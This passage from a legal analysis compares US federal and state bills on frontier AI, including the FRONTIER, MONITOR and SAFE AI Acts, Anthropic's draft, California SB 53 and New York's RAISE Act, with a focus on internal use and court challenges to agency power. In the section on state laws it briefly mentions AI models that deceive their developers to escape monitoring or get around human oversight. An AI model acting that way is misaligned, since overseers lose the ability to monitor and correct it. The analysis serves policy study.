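Supporters mostly compared the bill with the June draft. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes independent auditing of AI companies, praised its "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions". *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, quotes the consumer group as saying that the most advanced models need binding rules during development as well as after release. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong commentary, called it "a visibility bill at heart" with a big stick attached. This describes the bill's agency powers well, since they are modest until an emergency and then very large.

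ARI thought the bill improved on the June draft but objected to its preemption clause and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. The clause would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for outside auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risks. "New" might mean obligations that go beyond the federal ones, or only those a state adopts later. According to the sponsors' summary, the clause was aimed at existing laws in California, New York and Illinois, but the clause's wording is ambiguous enough that this could be disputed in court.

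In September, ARI and other groups made a broader criticism in a letter to Senate leaders. They wanted binding government safety standards and independent examination of models before companies deployed them "both internally and externally". The July bill only partly does this. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, but each developer would choose its own thresholds for deciding when a model is too dangerous.

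### The autumn revision

Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act in the autumn. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the new version no longer preempts stronger state laws. Obernolte, who had long wanted federal law to replace state AI laws, is not formally attached to it, although Trahan says they are still talking. The bill still relies on private verifiers and lets the government block dangerous models.

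Hashim and colleagues describe the revised bill as the least prescriptive of three serious proposals in Congress, with no binding federal safety standards. Developers have less to challenge in court when the agency has so little power to set standards. The lack of federal standards also matters less under the revision, because a state that finds the federal program too weak can add its own requirements.

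### The MONITOR Act

Sen. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to his announcement, which Targeted News Service carried. He called it "commonsense" regulation of the most advanced and most dangerous AI development. The bill would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach, which the Center for American Progress criticized as licensing without a statute.

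Express approval power would remove the major questions objection to licensing releases, but it would not help Commerce much with internal AI development. If the approval requirement applies only to release, a company could use a model in-house for a year without approval. An agency that interpreted "release" to include use by the company's own researchers would lose under *Loper Bright*, and a court would probably add that Congress had shown it knew how to create an approval system.

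The bill also relies on private verifiers, so it could raise the same private delegation question as the FRONTIER Act.

### The SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to authorizing the whole example rule. Reps. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline on November 19, and a discussion draft was out by early December. Jacobs said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that Americans' safety should never depend on "a company's promise". Maloy emphasized clear rules and room for states to add their own safeguards.

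Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. The models would have to meet safety standards set by the government. These powers would cover the testing in Part B and most of what the groups behind the September letter asked for.

The draft's most unusual provision would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, make companies specify and adhere to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model. CAISI could also make them keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

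That may be what the sponsors intend, but a court might not agree. The text Hashim and colleagues quote does not mention automated research. A developer could say that humans provide meaningful oversight if they read the results every Friday, even if AI systems design and run every experiment. It could also argue that each company chooses its own bound and that CAISI only enforces it. The government would reply that a bound is useless if the company can set it anywhere.

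Justice Barrett might accept the government's reading, since a power over automated research fits naturally in a provision about the pace of AI development. Justice Gorsuch would probably want Congress to grant that power explicitly. The sponsors could satisfy both with one sentence authorizing CAISI to limit or forbid the use of AI to automate AI research. They have time to add it, because Beyer has said they are still seeking comments on the text.

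The strongest nondelegation argument against any of these bills would also target the limits on growth. The power to decide how fast an entire industry may improve its products is so broad that a court would expect substantial guidance from Congress. If the final text did not specify which dangers justify a limit, or how strict a limit may be, a developer could compare it to the industrial codes in *Schechter Poultry*. Tying the limits to a list of specific harms would probably save them.

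Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills but criticize its timing. Commerce would get emergency powers almost at once, while most other measures would take 18 months to start.

### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill to lawmakers, and Politico published it on October 16. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only if it showed that the model posed an imminent harm of a kind listed in the bill.

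A statute with such a narrow trigger would be very hard to challenge as a delegation of power. Congress would have named both the power and the harms, so the obvious lawsuit would be about the facts. The narrow trigger is also defensible because an official who can block products on vague grounds can use that power to reward friends and punish critics.

But Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates were "viscerally angry". In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today.

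Hashim's comparison assumes that the government already has some power to stop a release. If a new law displaced the export controls that Commerce used in June, the department would lose a power that works in practice, though its legal basis is doubtful. It would gain a legally secure power that it could rarely use.

An imminence test is especially hard to apply to internal AI development. If a company's models gradually take over its research, the danger may build up over many months, and Commerce might never show that harm was imminent on a particular day. Anthropic said in October that it would revise the draft. Hashim and colleagues did not include the draft among the three serious bills they counted in December.

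### How state courts treat agencies

*Loper Bright* interpreted the federal APA, so it does not bind state courts when they interpret state statutes. The federal major questions and nondelegation doctrines do not limit state agencies either, although many states have their own rules that impose similar limits.

States differ widely on judicial deference to agencies. Florida's voters amended the state constitution in 2018 to forbid it. In California, under *Yamaha Corp. of America v. State Board of Equalization* (1998), judges use their own judgment and give an agency's reading of a statute whatever weight it deserves in the circumstances. This is close to *Skidmore* respect. But if the legislature has given the agency power to make law on a subject, judges ask only whether the rule is within that power and reasonably necessary.

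New York courts defer more to agencies on technical questions. Under *Kurcsics v. Merchants Mutual Insurance Co.* (1980), they accept an agency's reasonable reading of a statute if it depends on the agency's knowledge of how an industry works, but they decide pure questions of wording for themselves. Illinois courts give substantial weight to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute but are not bound by it.

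New York agencies face a separate obstacle in *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987). A state health council used its power to deal with "any matters affecting" public health to ban smoking in many indoor places after the legislature had repeatedly failed to agree on a bill. The state's highest court struck down the ban because the council had made policy that belonged to the legislature. *Boreali* resembles the major questions doctrine, and New York's courts adopted it decades before the Supreme Court named that doctrine.

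### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, expressly covers internal use of AI models. A large developer must publish a framework that addresses the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model will get around human oversight. It must also review its safety assessments before deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally". Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's emergency services office a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

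The word "extensively" would probably cause the first dispute. Much of a laboratory's use of a model falls between two researchers trying it out, which is not extensive, and a thousand copies writing code, which is. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem because it omits the word.

SB 53 uses the same 10²⁶ threshold. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions each year, but only the legislature can adopt them. The state therefore has little rulemaking power that anyone could challenge, but neither the department nor a court can update the threshold if it becomes obsolete.

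The law also shares the FRONTIER Act's gap in coverage of companies without products, and the gap is worse here because a developer counts as "large" only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

State incident reports reveal less about in-house work than reports under the FRONTIER Act would. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the California and New York laws generally require actual harm, such as a death or injury, before something counts as a critical safety incident. Neither the June federal draft nor the July bill included that requirement. Under SB 53, if a thief copied an unreleased model, the developer would have to report it only if someone was hurt. Both state laws do cover a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, which can happen entirely in-house.

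New York's RAISE Act, as amended before taking effect in January 2027, largely follows California's text, including its treatment of internal use. It also defines a frontier model in the statute. The main difference is that it creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services with power to make rules.

That office could probably decide what a report on internal use must contain, and New York's courts would respect its technical judgment. The office could not redefine a frontier model to include one trained with less computing power, because the statute sets the threshold. A rule like Part C would very likely fail under *Boreali*. The version of the bill the legislature first passed in 2025 would have banned deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban. A developer would argue that the office was trying to restore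 that ban by rule, in a stronger form.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with the other two as a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of those subjects naturally includes a power to approve research, so an Illinois agency that claimed that power would struggle to defend it, even before a sympathetic judge.

The table compares the main texts. A dash marks a point that public descriptions of a bill leave open.

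| Statute or bill | Does it name in-house use? | Who defines covered models? | What limits the agency? | Strongest challenge to agency power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Yes, throughout | Congress; Commerce may only raise the threshold | Separate grants of power; time limits on emergency orders | *Loper Bright*, over "imminent" and "minimum requirements" |
| FRONTIER Act, autumn revision | – | – | No binding federal safety standards | *Loper Bright*, if the agency set such standards anyway |
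| MONITOR Act | Approval applies to release | – | Approval power tied to release | *Loper Bright*, if the agency extended approval to in-house use |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Yes, tests before internal deployment | – | Most powers start after 18 months | Major questions, over a ban on automated research; nondelegation, over growth limits |
| Anthropic's draft | – | – | Harm must be imminent and on a list | A factual dispute over whether the harm qualifies |
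| California SB 53 | Yes, including "extensive" internal use | Legislature, with yearly agency advice | Very little rulemaking power | Few openings; a dispute over "extensively" is likelier |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, much as in California | Legislature | Rules must stay within the statute | *Boreali*, if the new office required approval for research |
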